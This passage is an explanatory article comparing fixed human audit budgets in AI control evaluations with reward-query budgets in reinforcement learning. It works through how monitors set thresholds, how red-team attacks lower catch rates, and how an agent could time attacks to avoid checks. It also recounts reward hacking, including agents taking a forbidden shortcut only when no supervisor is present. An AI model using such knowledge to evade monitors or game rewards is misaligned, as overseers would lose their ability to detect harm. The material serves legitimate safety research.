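# Fixed human audit budgets in AI control evaluations, compared with reward-query budgets

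## What are an audit budget and a reward query?

An audit budget is the share of an AI model's honest actions that trusted people can check for harm. The term is used in AI control, the study of how to use a capable model safely when it may be working against the people who run it. A reward query is a request that a learning system sends to a trusted source to find out how good something it did was. This term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Both terms exist because careful human judgement is slow and expensive while AI systems act all the time, so somebody has to decide where to use that judgement.

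### The control evaluation

Developers try to train models that have no harmful aims. AI control adds safeguards that should hold even if that training failed, and a control evaluation tests those safeguards. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, describes the test as a game in which a red team plays the model at its worst and a blue team builds the defences. Evaluators call the model "untrusted" because they assume it can't be trusted, though it may in fact be perfectly well behaved.

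Each run of the game gives the untrusted model a legitimate job, called the main task, and a hidden harmful one, called the side task. UK AISI's *Introducing ControlArena*, which presents a software library for such experiments, uses the example of a coding assistant that updates the settings of cloud servers. The red team may instruct the assistant to weaken the servers' security along the way. The result estimates what would happen if a model attacked of its own accord. It doesn't measure how often a model would do so, because the red team orders the attack.

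A monitor, usually another AI model, then rates how suspicious each action looks. In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026), who work at Redwood Research, an organisation that specialises in AI control, had each of five monitors score every record from 0 to 10 three times, and averaged the three scores. Trusted people check only what scores above a threshold, which the evaluators set so that the checks on honest work fit the budget. An audit is one such check, in which a person decides whether an action was harmful. The amount of work each audit covers varies between experiments. Olmo and colleagues flag whole trajectories, meaning the complete record of a model's work on one task, and a trajectory takes much more work to audit than a single command.

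The audit budget, b, is the fraction of honest actions that people audit. If a model takes 10,000 honest actions and b is 1%, people audit 100 of them. Statisticians would call b a false-positive rate, or the rate of false alarms. It excludes harmful actions because, if attacks are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their time on honest ones, and developers have to plan for that time.

With a 1% budget, people should see far more than 1% of the attacks, because a good monitor gives harmful actions higher scores than honest ones. A threshold that lets through 99% of honest actions might stop, say, 70% of harmful ones. That 70% would be the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that people audit, assuming the auditors make no mistakes. Only a monitor that assigned scores at random would have a catch rate equal to the budget, b.

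In a control evaluation, safety is the probability that an attempt at harm is caught or fails. For example, if audits catch 60 of 100 attempts, 30 of the rest fail because the model bungles the side task, and 10 succeed, safety is 90%. Olmo and colleagues instead divide the caught attempts by the sum of caught attempts and undetected successes. This leaves out the 30 unseen failures, so the same experiment scores 60/70, or about 86%. Their definition suits a model that can keep trying after an unseen failure, because what matters then is whether it is caught before it succeeds undetected. Both definitions are valid, so identical safeguards can be reported as 86% safe in one place and 90% safe in another.

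Control evaluations report usefulness, the share of legitimate tasks completed successfully, as well as safety, because a developer could reach 100% safety by never running the model. ControlArena includes a fallback that replaces suspicious output with the lower-quality work of a weaker, trusted model. If the main tasks were too easy, the blue team could give them all to the trusted model without losing usefulness, and would then learn nothing about the safeguards. UK AISI's research agenda *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* therefore asks for main tasks that the strongest models do reasonably well and weaker models do much worse.

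### The learning agent

A robot that cleans an office, an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), can illustrate reinforcement learning. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Its reward is a number it receives after it acts, and it learns by changing its policy to increase its reward.

The office's owners care about the true reward, which Amodei and colleagues describe roughly as how happy a user would be with the work after spending a few hours looking at it in detail. Nobody has a few hours to spare after every cleaning, so the robot trains on a proxy reward, an easily measured stand-in such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The two rewards usually agree, but they differ when the robot sweeps a mess under the rug. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024)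 starts from the same distinction, noting that a precise reward function for a task is hard to write down and a rough one is much easier.

Now suppose a manager will, on request, properly inspect one night's work and grade it. The manager is a true-reward oracle, a source that can be asked how good an action or an episode really was. An episode is one complete run of the task, which here is one night. Each request is a query, and the query budget is the maximum number of inspections the manager will agree to do.

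Regret is the total value the robot loses, compared with always choosing the best option, because it doesn't know which option is best. Suppose a thorough clean is truly worth 10 marks and a mess under the rug is worth 2. If the robot hides the mess on 10 nights out of 30 before an inspection corrects it, it loses 8 marks on each of those 10 nights, so its regret is 80. Nights without an inspection count in full.

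Real oracles often return something less informative than a mark, or a different kind of answer. In the 2024 work on corrective actions, the agent shows a human labeller a short segment of its behaviour, and the labeller replies with what the agent should have done instead. Other researchers ask people which of two clips they prefer. These answers all carry information about the true reward, but 700 comparisons and 700 marks provide different amounts of it, even though both can be called a budget of 700 queries.

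### Reward on a few episodes, a score on all of them

Amodei and colleagues framed the robot's problem as a research problem called scalable oversight, and asked how to get the most from a "limited oversight budget". Their framework was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes, but evaluators judge it on the reward from every episode.

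They described two main ways to choose the episodes in which the agent sees its reward. In the random version, the choice is random. In the active version, the agent requests the reward wherever seeing it would help most, and it should use few requests and little total training time. They found the active version more interesting.

A simple approach is to throw away the episodes without a reward and train in the ordinary way on the rest. Amodei and colleagues took this as the baseline to beat and expected it to be very slow. They wanted the agent to learn almost as quickly as if every episode had carried its reward. To do that, the agent has to find its own proxies for the reward and learn when they are reliable. The cleaning robot might discover that asking someone "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation quite well, and later that checking for visible dirt predicts it nearly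 as well with even less effort. It could then learn a great deal from a handful of true evaluations.

They also expected the approach to encourage honesty. An agent that relies on the user's reaction as easily obtained feedback about the real reward has a reason not to hide a mess under the rug, because doing so would break the link between the two. They argued for this but did not test it. They proposed modest experiments, starting with simple control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes, and then moving to Atari games in which the agent asks how many points it scored on particular frames.

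Within about a year, a team that included two of the same researchers ran a fuller test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. With 700 queries answered by people, the agents nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 queries the agents learned substantially on most of them but often fell short of ordinary training.

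The team could measure the shortfall because it knew the true reward and the agents did not. It also used the true reward to build a synthetic oracle, a program that answers queries without human error. On the robotics tasks, human answers were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as the program's, except on one task where they did better. Chosen queries may not always beat random ones. The method sent people the pairs of clips on which several reward predictors disagreed most, and on some tasks this selection rule made performance worse.

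Feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions. That percentage is of all the agents' experience, whereas a 1% audit budget is a percentage of honest actions only.

### Scoring by a reward the agent cannot see

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning needs a true reward that evaluators can compute but the agent mostly cannot see. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides a set of test environments with this separation. In each one, an agent moves one step at a time on a board of at most ten by ten cells. The agent receives a visible reward, R, but evaluators score its behavior on a hidden performance function, R*, which represents what the designers wanted.

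In the boat race, R gives 3 points whenever the boat enters an arrow tile in the right direction, and R* measures net progress clockwise around the track. The boat can earn as much visible reward by moving back and forth over one tile as by racing, but it makes no net progress. In the tomato garden, the agent earns reward for plants that look watered. If it puts a bucket over its head, every plant looks watered, but R* counts only the plants that are actually watered.

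The absent supervisor environment is the most relevant to audits. A coin flip decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can tell. A shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that deducts 30 points from the visible reward only when the supervisor is present. The true score, R*, always deducts them. In a version used in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), the unsupervised shortcut gives a visible reward of 47 and a true score of 17, while the long route gives 41 on both. An agent that maximises visible reward will therefore take the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent.

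Both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried did so. They also moved back and forth in the boat race and put on the bucket. They earned high visible reward but scored poorly on R*.

Leike and colleagues granted that it looks unfair to expect an agent to optimise a number it never sees. They kept the design because, they argued, faulty rewards are likely in practice and people want agents that follow an objective in spirit. They accepted solutions that use human feedback during training, as long as nobody gives feedback on behaviour in the evaluation environment. In the terms used above, the query budget during the test is zero. R* also combines task performance and safety in a single number, so an agent that stands still and harms nothing can score below one that reaches the goal unsafely.

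Language models also show the gap between R and R* seen in the 2017 algorithms. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text. In the absent supervisor environment, GPT-5-mini, since overtaken by newer models, averaged 28.09 on visible reward and 13.39 on hidden reward. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap. The unfairness objection partly applies here too, because the prompts left out the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. But a reasoning version of the same model reached 48.42 without that instruction, so the missing instruction explains only part of the failure.

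Gallego gave language models access to an oracle, computed from the hidden function R*, that returns one bit per step to flag a dangerous action. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings after three rounds of three episodes was zero in all five gridworlds tested. The oracle was accurate and covered every step of every episode, so the experiment tests how little information each answer can contain but leaves open how few answers an agent needs.

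### Are the two scores comparable?

UK AISI lists scalable oversight and control as two areas that need benchmarks. Scalable oversight addresses cases where people lack the time, money or expertise to evaluate everything, while control addresses cases where the model may be trying to evade their oversight. In control research, a set of safeguards reached 80% safety at a 1% audit budget, and in scalable oversight research, a learning agent came close to the best possible reward after true feedback on 1% of its episodes. Both results describe what a system achieved with a small amount of trusted judgement. Are the scores comparable, so that progress on one counts as evidence about the other?

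## How does a control evaluation score a fixed audit budget?

A control score comes from two sets of runs. In the honest runs, the untrusted model does only its main task, and in the attack runs it also attempts the side task. Evaluators use the honest runs to set the threshold and the attack runs to count how many attacks are caught.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose evaluators have recorded 10,000 honest actions and the budget, b, is 1%. The monitor scores all 10,000. The evaluators sort the scores from highest to lowest and put the threshold between the 100th and the 101st, so that people would audit exactly 100 honest actions. They keep the same threshold when the monitor scores the harmful actions. If 74 out of 200 harmful actions score above it, the catch rate is 37%.

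The harmful actions have no influence on the threshold. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, write the aim as a maximisation with a limit attached:

maximise P(score > threshold | harmful), subject to P(score > threshold | honest) ≤ b.

The first probability is the catch rate, and the second is the share of honest work that people audit. In their own tests, b was 5%, and they set the threshold on 620 harmless runs, so about 31 of those runs scored above it.

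A threshold is meaningful only alongside the honest scores used to set it. *Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, with monitors that scored suspicion from 0 to 100. At a 5% audit budget, the threshold for the monitor Claude Haiku 4.5 was 15 for one agent and 69 for another, GPT-5.2. For a second monitor, GPT-5.0-mini, the threshold was 26 on the same GPT-5.2 runs.

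Those two monitors gave GPT-5.2's attacks similar average suspicion scores, 66.5 and 67. Yet at a 1% audit budget, Haiku caught 25% of the attacks and GPT-5.0-mini caught 58%. The difference came from the honest runs. Haiku gave them an average score of 21, with some in the 60s, while GPT-5.0-mini gave them an average of 10. When a monitor often gives honest runs high scores, auditing those runs uses up the budget.

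When scores are coarse, a threshold may not match the audit budget exactly. If 300 honest actions tie for the highest score, no threshold selects exactly 100 of them. The evaluators can then audit a random third of the tied actions, or raise the threshold and use less than the full budget.

### From catches to safety

Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov compute the catch rate only over attack runs in which the agent completed the side task. Including bungled attempts would mix up the monitor's skill with the agent's incompetence. To get from there to safety, evaluators also need the share of attempts that would succeed if nobody intervened. Call that share s and the catch rate among them c. Then

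safety = 1 − s × (1 − c).

The red team usually tries several attacks, and the evaluators report the lowest safety that any of them produces. An average would be misleading because an untrusted model could choose its attack. If safety is 90% against two attacks and 20% against a third, the average is 67%, but safety is only 20% if the model uses the third attack. Trying more attacks can lower the reported result but never raise it, so the result is an upper limit on safety against the best possible attack.

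The attack with the lowest catch rate doesn't always produce the lowest safety. Suppose attack A would succeed 90% of the time and audits catch half of the successes, while attack B would succeed 30% of the time and audits catch a fifth. Safety is 55% against A and 76% against B, even though B is harder to catch.

In *Control OSWorld*, the red team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to attack in two different ways. At a 1% audit budget, the same monitor caught 92% of the completed attacks under one set of instructions and 85% under the other. The threshold was the same in both cases because the honest runs were identical. If a single catch rate is reported for that monitor, it should be the 85%.

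Evaluators must also decide when a catch comes too late. One version of the monitor read each complete run and scored it once. Another scored every step before the computer carried it out, and a flag counted only if it came no later than the step that completed the side task. Against the same attacks, again at a 1% budget, the first version caught 85% and the second caught 49%. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov attribute the drop to the monitor having less context for each judgement.

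The counting rule probably contributed as well. It counts an honest run as a false alarm if any of its steps scores above the threshold, so a long run has many chances to set off an alarm. The average honest step scored 8.2, but the highest-scoring step of an honest run averaged 15.6. If people could audit 1% of individual steps, and alarms were independent across steps, a run of 75 steps (the longest the experiment allowed) would have a 53% chance of containing at least one alarm. A 1% budget is therefore very different when counted in steps rather than runs.

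The design of the side tasks also affects the catch rate. UK AISI asks that side tasks not require tools or permissions that the main task doesn't need. Otherwise the blue team could flag every use of those extra tools or permissions, and the catch rate would be high for a reason that might not hold outside the test.

### Why the budget is a false-positive rate

People who run a model in practice don't know which actions are honest, so their reviewers' time is really a share of all actions. If a fraction p of all actions is harmful, the share that people audit is

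b × (1 − p) + c × p.

When p is tiny, the second term almost disappears and the total is almost exactly b, so the false-positive rate is practically equal to the share of actions that reviewers audit. With 10,000 honest actions, one harmful action and a catch rate of 37%, reviewers should expect to do 100.37 audits, 100 of them on honest actions.

They differ when harm is common. If one action in ten were harmful, the same monitor at the same threshold would send 4.6% of all actions to people for review, more than four times the planned work. *StepShield* (2026) reports results on a test set where a fairly high share of cases, 8.1%, were harmful. Its best detector caught 95.4% of the harmful cases and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the rest. It would therefore flag about 12.9% of all cases, and 60% of those flagged would be harmful.

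If only one case in 10,000 were harmful, the same detector would flag about 5.6% of all cases, and roughly one alert in 600 would be real, even though the detector would be no worse at telling harmful work from honest work. Control evaluations therefore fix the false-positive rate rather than the share of alerts that are real, because that share depends on how often the model attacks.

### Random audits as a baseline

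The simplest way to use 100 audits on 10,000 actions is to choose which actions to audit at random. A single harmful action then has a 1% chance of being audited. If the model takes n harmful actions, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% at n = 69 and 95% at n = 299. Random audits can therefore expose a model that misbehaves constantly, but they offer almost no protection against a single disastrous action.

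Random audits have one advantage over a monitor, which is that their catch rate is the same for every attack. The red team can't lower it by making an attack look less suspicious. A monitor's catch rate can vary between attacks, and its lowest could fall below b if some type of harmful action looks more ordinary than honest ones.

For this reason, a monitor's results should be compared with those of random selection at the same rate. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes this comparison for a monitor that stops an agent from answering when something seems to have gone wrong. The monitor produced an apparent gain of 23 percentage points, but only about 4 of them came from choosing the right cases, and the rest came from stopping the agent so often. In another comparison, the monitor stopped 186 answers, of which 100 would have been wrong. Stopping the same number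 at random would have been expected to catch about 130 wrong answers. The same arithmetic applies to control evaluations, although the errors here were ordinary mistakes and very common, while attacks in a control evaluation are rare.

### Adding a monitor

A simple model shows how much a monitor can add. Suppose the suspicion scores of honest actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful actions follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 2. The curves overlap, so some honest actions get higher suspicion scores than some harmful ones.

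Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse operation, which turns a share back into a position on the curve. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives the catch rate from these in a few lines:

1. The share of honest scores above a threshold t is 1 − Φ(t). Setting this equal to b gives t = Φ⁻¹(1 − b), which is the same as −Φ⁻¹(b) because the curve is symmetrical.
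2. The harmful scores are shifted up by d, so the share of them above t is 1 − Φ(t − d), which equals Φ(d − t).
3. Substituting the threshold from step 1 gives: catch rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + d).

With b = 1%, Φ⁻¹(b) is −2.33. Adding d = 2 gives −0.33, and 37% of a standard normal distribution lies below that. So the same 100 audits catch a lone harmful action 37% of the time instead of 1%.

| Audit budget, b | Audits per 10,000 honest actions | Threshold | Catch rate, random audits | Catch rate, with the monitor |
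|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 1% | 100 | 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 200 | 2.05 | 2% | 48% |
| 4% | 400 | 1.75 | 4% | 60% |
| 8% | 800 | 1.41 | 8% | 72% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.28 | 10% | 76% |
| 16% | 1,600 | 0.99 | 16% | 84% |

These are exact values for the model; a real evaluation would estimate them from a limited number of runs, with sampling error.

Between 1% and 16%, each doubling of the budget adds 11 to 13 percentage points to the catch rate. The gain stays nearly constant because each doubling adds twice as many audits as the one before, and each added audit is roughly half as likely to find harm. A score at the 1% threshold is 14 times as common among harmful actions as among honest ones. That ratio falls to 8 at the 2% threshold, about 4.5 at 4% and about 2.2 at 8%.

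The pattern does not hold at either end. Going from 0.125% to 0.25% adds only about 6 points, and going from 32% to 64% adds about 5, because the monitor has already caught 94%. But in the range where most budgets fall, each extra audit quickly becomes less productive. The first 100 audits catch 37% of harmful actions, the next 100 add 11 points, and another 200 raise the total from 48% to 60%.

Repeated attacks are harder to reason about with a monitor than with random audits. If two harmful actions had independent scores, a 1% budget would catch at least one of them 61% of the time. Random draws are independent by construction, but a model that tries the same trick twice will probably get a similar monitor score both times, so the second attempt may add very little to the chance of a catch. The calculation also assumes the attacks are fixed, but an agent that anticipates checks could time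 or shape its attacks to avoid them.

### Why 0.92 and 37% describe the same monitor

Researchers often summarise a monitor in a different way, by plotting its catch rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUC) is 0.5 for a monitor that scores at random and 1 for a monitor that ranks every harmful action above every honest one.

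The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. In the example, the difference between two such scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. The general formula in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the same value.

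A monitor with an AUC of 0.92 can catch only 37% of harmful actions when the audit budget is 1%. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful action scores higher than a random honest one, but to be audited under this budget, a harmful action has to score higher than 99% of honest actions. A typical harmful action, with a score of 2, scores higher than only 97.7% of them, so it isn't audited.

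The AUC is in effect the average catch rate over every possible budget from 0% to 100%. Budgets of 1% or less contribute less than 0.004 of the 0.92, and more than half of the total comes from budgets above 50%, which are too large for anyone to use in practice. Monitors with the same AUC can therefore perform very differently at the actual audit budget. In the examples below, honest scores keep a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only the harmful scores change.

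| Mean of harmful scores | Standard deviation of harmful scores | AUC | Catch rate at b = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 7% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3.16 | 2 | 0.92 | 66% |

Privacy researchers ran into this problem with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, examined a simple method that guessed correctly 60% of the time on a balanced set of records but identified no members when false positives were held to 0.1%. They recommended reporting the true-positive rate, which is their field's catch rate, at a fixed and very low false-positive rate, along with the full curve on a logarithmic scale that makes the low end visible. Later work followed this recommendation. *ImpMIA* (2025), for example, describes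 two methods with an AUC of about 0.81 each, one of which identifies far more members than the other when false positives must be very rare.

The difference affects reviewers' workload. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested systems that look for unusual events in surveillance video. Even for systems trained and tested on the same collection of videos, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour at the threshold that caught 90% of the unusual frames. An hour of video at ten frames a second contains only 36,000 frames, so such a system would save a reviewer little work.

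The AUC is still useful when the budget isn't known yet, and it varies less between small samples. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov report it alongside catch rates at budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%, and a partial AUC covering only budgets up to 3%. The catch rate is the better measure of what a specific number of audits, such as 100, will achieve.

### The best use of a fixed budget

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more common it is among harmful actions than among honest ones. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that ranking by this ratio is the best way to use a fixed allowance of false alarms. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* states that no test of the same size or smaller has more power than the likelihood-ratio test. In a control evaluation, size is the audit budget and power is the catch rate.

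A small example shows why. Suppose a monitor can sort actions into four groups:

| Group | Share of honest actions | Share of harmful actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 20% | 40 |
| B | 0.5% | 10% | 20 |
| C | 4% | 30% | 7.5 |
| D | 95% | 40% | 0.4 |

With a 1% budget, people can audit all of A and B and catch 30% of the harmful actions. Group C contains more harmful actions than A, but the same budget would cover only a quarter of C and catch 7.5% of the total.

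The general proof uses an exchange argument. If a rule audits some actions with a ratio of 7.5 but skips others with a ratio of 20, evaluators can swap them so that the number of honest audits stays the same and the number of catches rises. Swaps stop helping only when every audited action has a ratio at least as high as every skipped action. If harm is equally rare across the actions being compared, its rarity doesn't affect their order, so evaluators can find the best ranking without knowing how often the model attacks.

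In the example with two bell curves, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x. Ranking actions by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio, so 37% is the most that anyone using that score could catch while auditing 1% of honest actions. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* calls a score "proper" if the likelihood ratio rises with it.

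Some scores lack this property. If harmful scores had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, an attack would be about 17 times as likely as honest work to score −4, but slightly less likely to score 1. The best rule would then audit actions with very low scores as well as those with high scores, and a single threshold would miss the low ones.

The lemma ranks actions by the evidence the monitor has, and better evidence can raise the limit. When Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov removed the agent's written explanations of its actions, the catch rate at a 1% budget fell from 92% to 65%. Rearranging the remaining scores probably could not have made up for that loss.

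In practice nobody knows the true likelihood ratio. Carlini and colleagues call the exact test intractable in their setting and approximate it with bell curves. In control evaluations, the ratio also depends on the attack, because harmful actions look different under different attacks. The best ranking against one attack may be poor against another, so the lemma doesn't identify a single ranking with the highest worst-case score. It also assumes that all harmful actions are equally bad and all audits take equally long. If some audits take ten minutes and others take a day, it is better to rank actions by the harm that auditing them is expected to prevent per hour of auditing.

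Even so, the lemma shows why a better ranking can help as much as a larger staff. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report a task as finished when it isn't. With people reviewing the same number of cases, simple classifiers trained on past examples found four to eight times as many of these false reports as the best language model judge.

### How the safeguards affect usefulness

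Evaluators measure usefulness on honest runs to see how much the safeguards reduce it when the model is behaving well. Attack runs can give a different result. In *Control OSWorld*, GPT-5.2 completed fewer main tasks when it was also pursuing a side task. When reporting main-task success, Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov excluded 27 task pairs in which completing the side task automatically spoiled the main one.

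An audit alone doesn't change usefulness. When a reviewer finds nothing wrong with an honest action and lets it stand, the task succeeds or fails as it would have without the audit. The audit budget already includes the reviewer's time. If the work had to wait for the reviewer, the delay could still matter, but it would affect a score based on completed tasks only if it caused a task to fail.

Blocking is different because each false alarm stops honest work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) defines utility as the percentage of harmless runs that its defence allows, so the false-positive rate is 100 minus utility. This definition counts a run as useful even if the agent fails at its task. Under the definition used in control evaluations, the usefulness of a model that completes a share u of its tasks would fall to u × (1 − b) if the safeguards blocked a share b of tasks at random.

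Replacing suspicious work with the work of a weaker trusted model preserves more usefulness. If the trusted model completes a share v of the tasks, usefulness becomes u × (1 − b) + v × b. Both formulas assume that the tasks that set off alarms are no harder or easier than the rest. If difficult tasks tend to look suspicious, replacement reduces usefulness more, because the trusted model is weakest on those tasks.

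Replacement and blocking don't need a person to read each case, so developers can apply them to far more actions than they could afford to audit. Suppose the untrusted model completes 90% of its tasks and the trusted model 50%, each task consists of one action, and every attack that gets through succeeds. With the monitor from the two bell curves, the pairs of scores are as follows:

| Safeguards | Safety | Usefulness |
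|---|---|---|
| Audit the most suspicious 1% | 37% | 90% |
| Audit 1%, replace the next 9% | 76% | 86.4% |
| Audit 1%, block the next 9% | 76% | 81.9% |
| Give every task to the trusted model | 100% | 50% |

The first three rows all use a 1% audit budget, so the difference between 37% and 76% safety comes entirely from what happens to the unaudited work.

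## How does a learning agent's score depend on its reward queries?

A learning agent changes its behaviour after the oracle answers, so its score depends on when it asks as well as how often. An answer can improve only later nights' work, so a query on the last night comes too late to help. Theorists study this trade-off in a simple problem called the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the agent picks one of several options and earns a random reward. Each option has its own average reward, which the agent doesn't know.

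### Paying to see a reward

In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees every reward it earns. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that still earns a reward in every round but sees it only if it pays a query cost, c. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates the problem with a medical trial of two cheap treatments, in which doctors' assessments cost £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. Assessing the next patient will still cost £5,000, though there may be little left to gain from it.

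Over T rounds, the regret is

Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c × Qₜ) ].

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward the agent earns in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent queries in that round and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all T rounds, and E is the average over chance. The cleaning robot that lost 80 marks by hiding the mess on 10 nights would have a regret of 95 if it had also lost 5 marks for each of three inspections.

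If c is zero, the problem is an ordinary bandit problem and the agent may as well query the reward every time. If c is more than the agent could ever gain by learning, the agent should never query the reward and just pick whichever option seemed best beforehand.

### Ask first, then stop

In a bandit, the best plan is to query in every round up to some point and then stop. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that skips a query starts the next round with no new information and one fewer round in which to use an answer, so a query that wasn't worth the penalty in one round is worth even less in the next.

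Finding the right moment to stop is much harder. An exact calculation has to cover every set of beliefs the agent could end up with, which for two options and 10,000 rounds means on the order of 10¹⁶ cases. Schulze and Evans point out that some of the usual shortcuts fail completely. Many learning algorithms form a guess about the rewards, often an optimistic one, and act as if it were true. This gives them no reason to query the rewards, so they never do and never learn.

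Weighing the penalty for a query against the value of a single answer doesn't work either, because one more answer rarely changes which option looks best, though fifty might. Krueger and colleagues' own method estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change which option looks best. The agent stops querying when the total penalty for those queries exceeds a set multiple of the regret it expects if it commits now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this method never quite beat the other methods, but it was more robust to changes in the penalty.

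### Why regret grows faster when looking has a price

Suppose two options differ in average reward by D. Rewards are noisy, and the average of m noisy rewards is typically off by about 1/√m. The agent therefore needs roughly 1/D² answers before the error is smaller than the difference it is looking for. The growth of regret follows from this, up to constants:

1. In an ordinary bandit, trying the worse option costs D each time. Finding out which option is better costs about D × 1/D², or 1/D.
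2. With a query cost, each answer also costs c, however small D is. Finding out costs about c/D².
3. An agent that never finds out loses up to D in every round, or T × D in total.
4. The worst value of D is the one that makes finding out as expensive as not finding out. In an ordinary bandit that is D = 1/√T, and the regret is about T^(1/2). With a query cost it is D = (c/T)^(1/3), and the regret is about c^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

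With c = 1, the worst-case regret is therefore on the order of 464 instead of 100 over 10,000 rounds, and 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. The agent still learns, because its regret per round falls from 0.046 in the shorter run to 0.01 in the longer one, but an ordinary bandit agent improves faster. Theorists call problems with T^(1/2) growth "easy" and those with T^(2/3) growth "hard". In a "hopeless" problem, regret grows in proportion to T, so the agent never improves.

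### States that are never worth a query

In most tasks, an action also moves the agent to a new state, and the rewards in some states don't affect any decision. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment called "long-Y", shaped like a Y with a long stem. The agent walks along the stem and then takes one of two branches. It passes through every stem state whatever it does, so those rewards add the same amount to every policy's total. Only the two states at the tips are worth querying. If the Y had ten states and the agent queried each 25 times, it would waste 200 of its 250 queries.

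Which rewards an agent should query depends on where the paths fork. In a second example, from Schulze and Evans, they fork at the first step, so every later reward helps the agent choose between them, and it should query everywhere. An agent can learn the layout without querying rewards, because it always sees where its actions lead. In such tasks it may do best to explore first and query later, which would make no sense in a bandit.

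Krueger and colleagues ran simulations of 4,096 episodes in which each reward query lowered the agent's score. In the long-Y environment, methods that estimated the value of knowing each state's reward did better than the others because they did not query the stem. In a straight chain of states with a reward only at the far end, the same methods earned more reward than the others, but lost so much to query deductions that they scored lower overall. When the deduction per query was large, an agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain.

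### A cap instead of a price

A penalty for each query, c, is only useful if somebody can express it in the same units as the reward. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation system that annoys its users by asking for ratings. Nobody knows how much better the recommendations would have to be to make up for one annoyed user, but the operator can still limit the number of requests. Efroni and colleagues therefore gave the agent a query budget, B, and left c × Qₜ out of the regret.

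Under their rule for using the budget, confidence-budget matching, the agent queries an option's reward only if the option's confidence interval is wider than about √(A/B), where A is the number of options and B is the query budget. The confidence interval is the range that probably contains the option's average reward, and after m answers its width is about 1/√m. The agent therefore queries only while m < B/A, which limits each option to an equal share of the budget. With 1,000 queries and four options, the agent stops asking about an option after 250 answers. If the operator raises the budget later, the shares grow and the agent can start asking again.

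A simpler agent that queries whenever it can does about as well as the matching rule if what it faces is random, but the matching rule also works against an adversary.

Efroni and colleagues proved that no strategy can guarantee a regret much below T × √(A/B), and that their rule comes close to this limit. To halve its worst-case regret, an agent needs four times as many queries. If it can query in only 1% of rounds, its worst-case regret is about ten times what it would be if it saw every reward, because 1/√0.01 is 10. If the agent receives all its queries at the very end, they are almost useless, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

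The loss can be much smaller in tasks with long episodes. Efroni and colleagues showed that one query per episode keeps the worst-case regret at the same order as seeing the reward at every step. In episodes of 100 steps, that is 1% of the rewards. The agent still sees where each action leads, and learning this already adds about as much regret as the missing rewards do.

A per-query penalty and a cap on queries involve the same trade-off. Ignoring A, if each query subtracts c from the score, B queries subtract c × B and leave a regret of about T/√B from poor choices. The two are equal when B = (T/c)^(2/3), which matches the T^(2/3) growth rate derived above. With T = 10,000 and c = 1, B is about 464. An operator who sets a cap implicitly chooses a penalty, even if they can't name one.

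### How many queries it takes to tell two options apart

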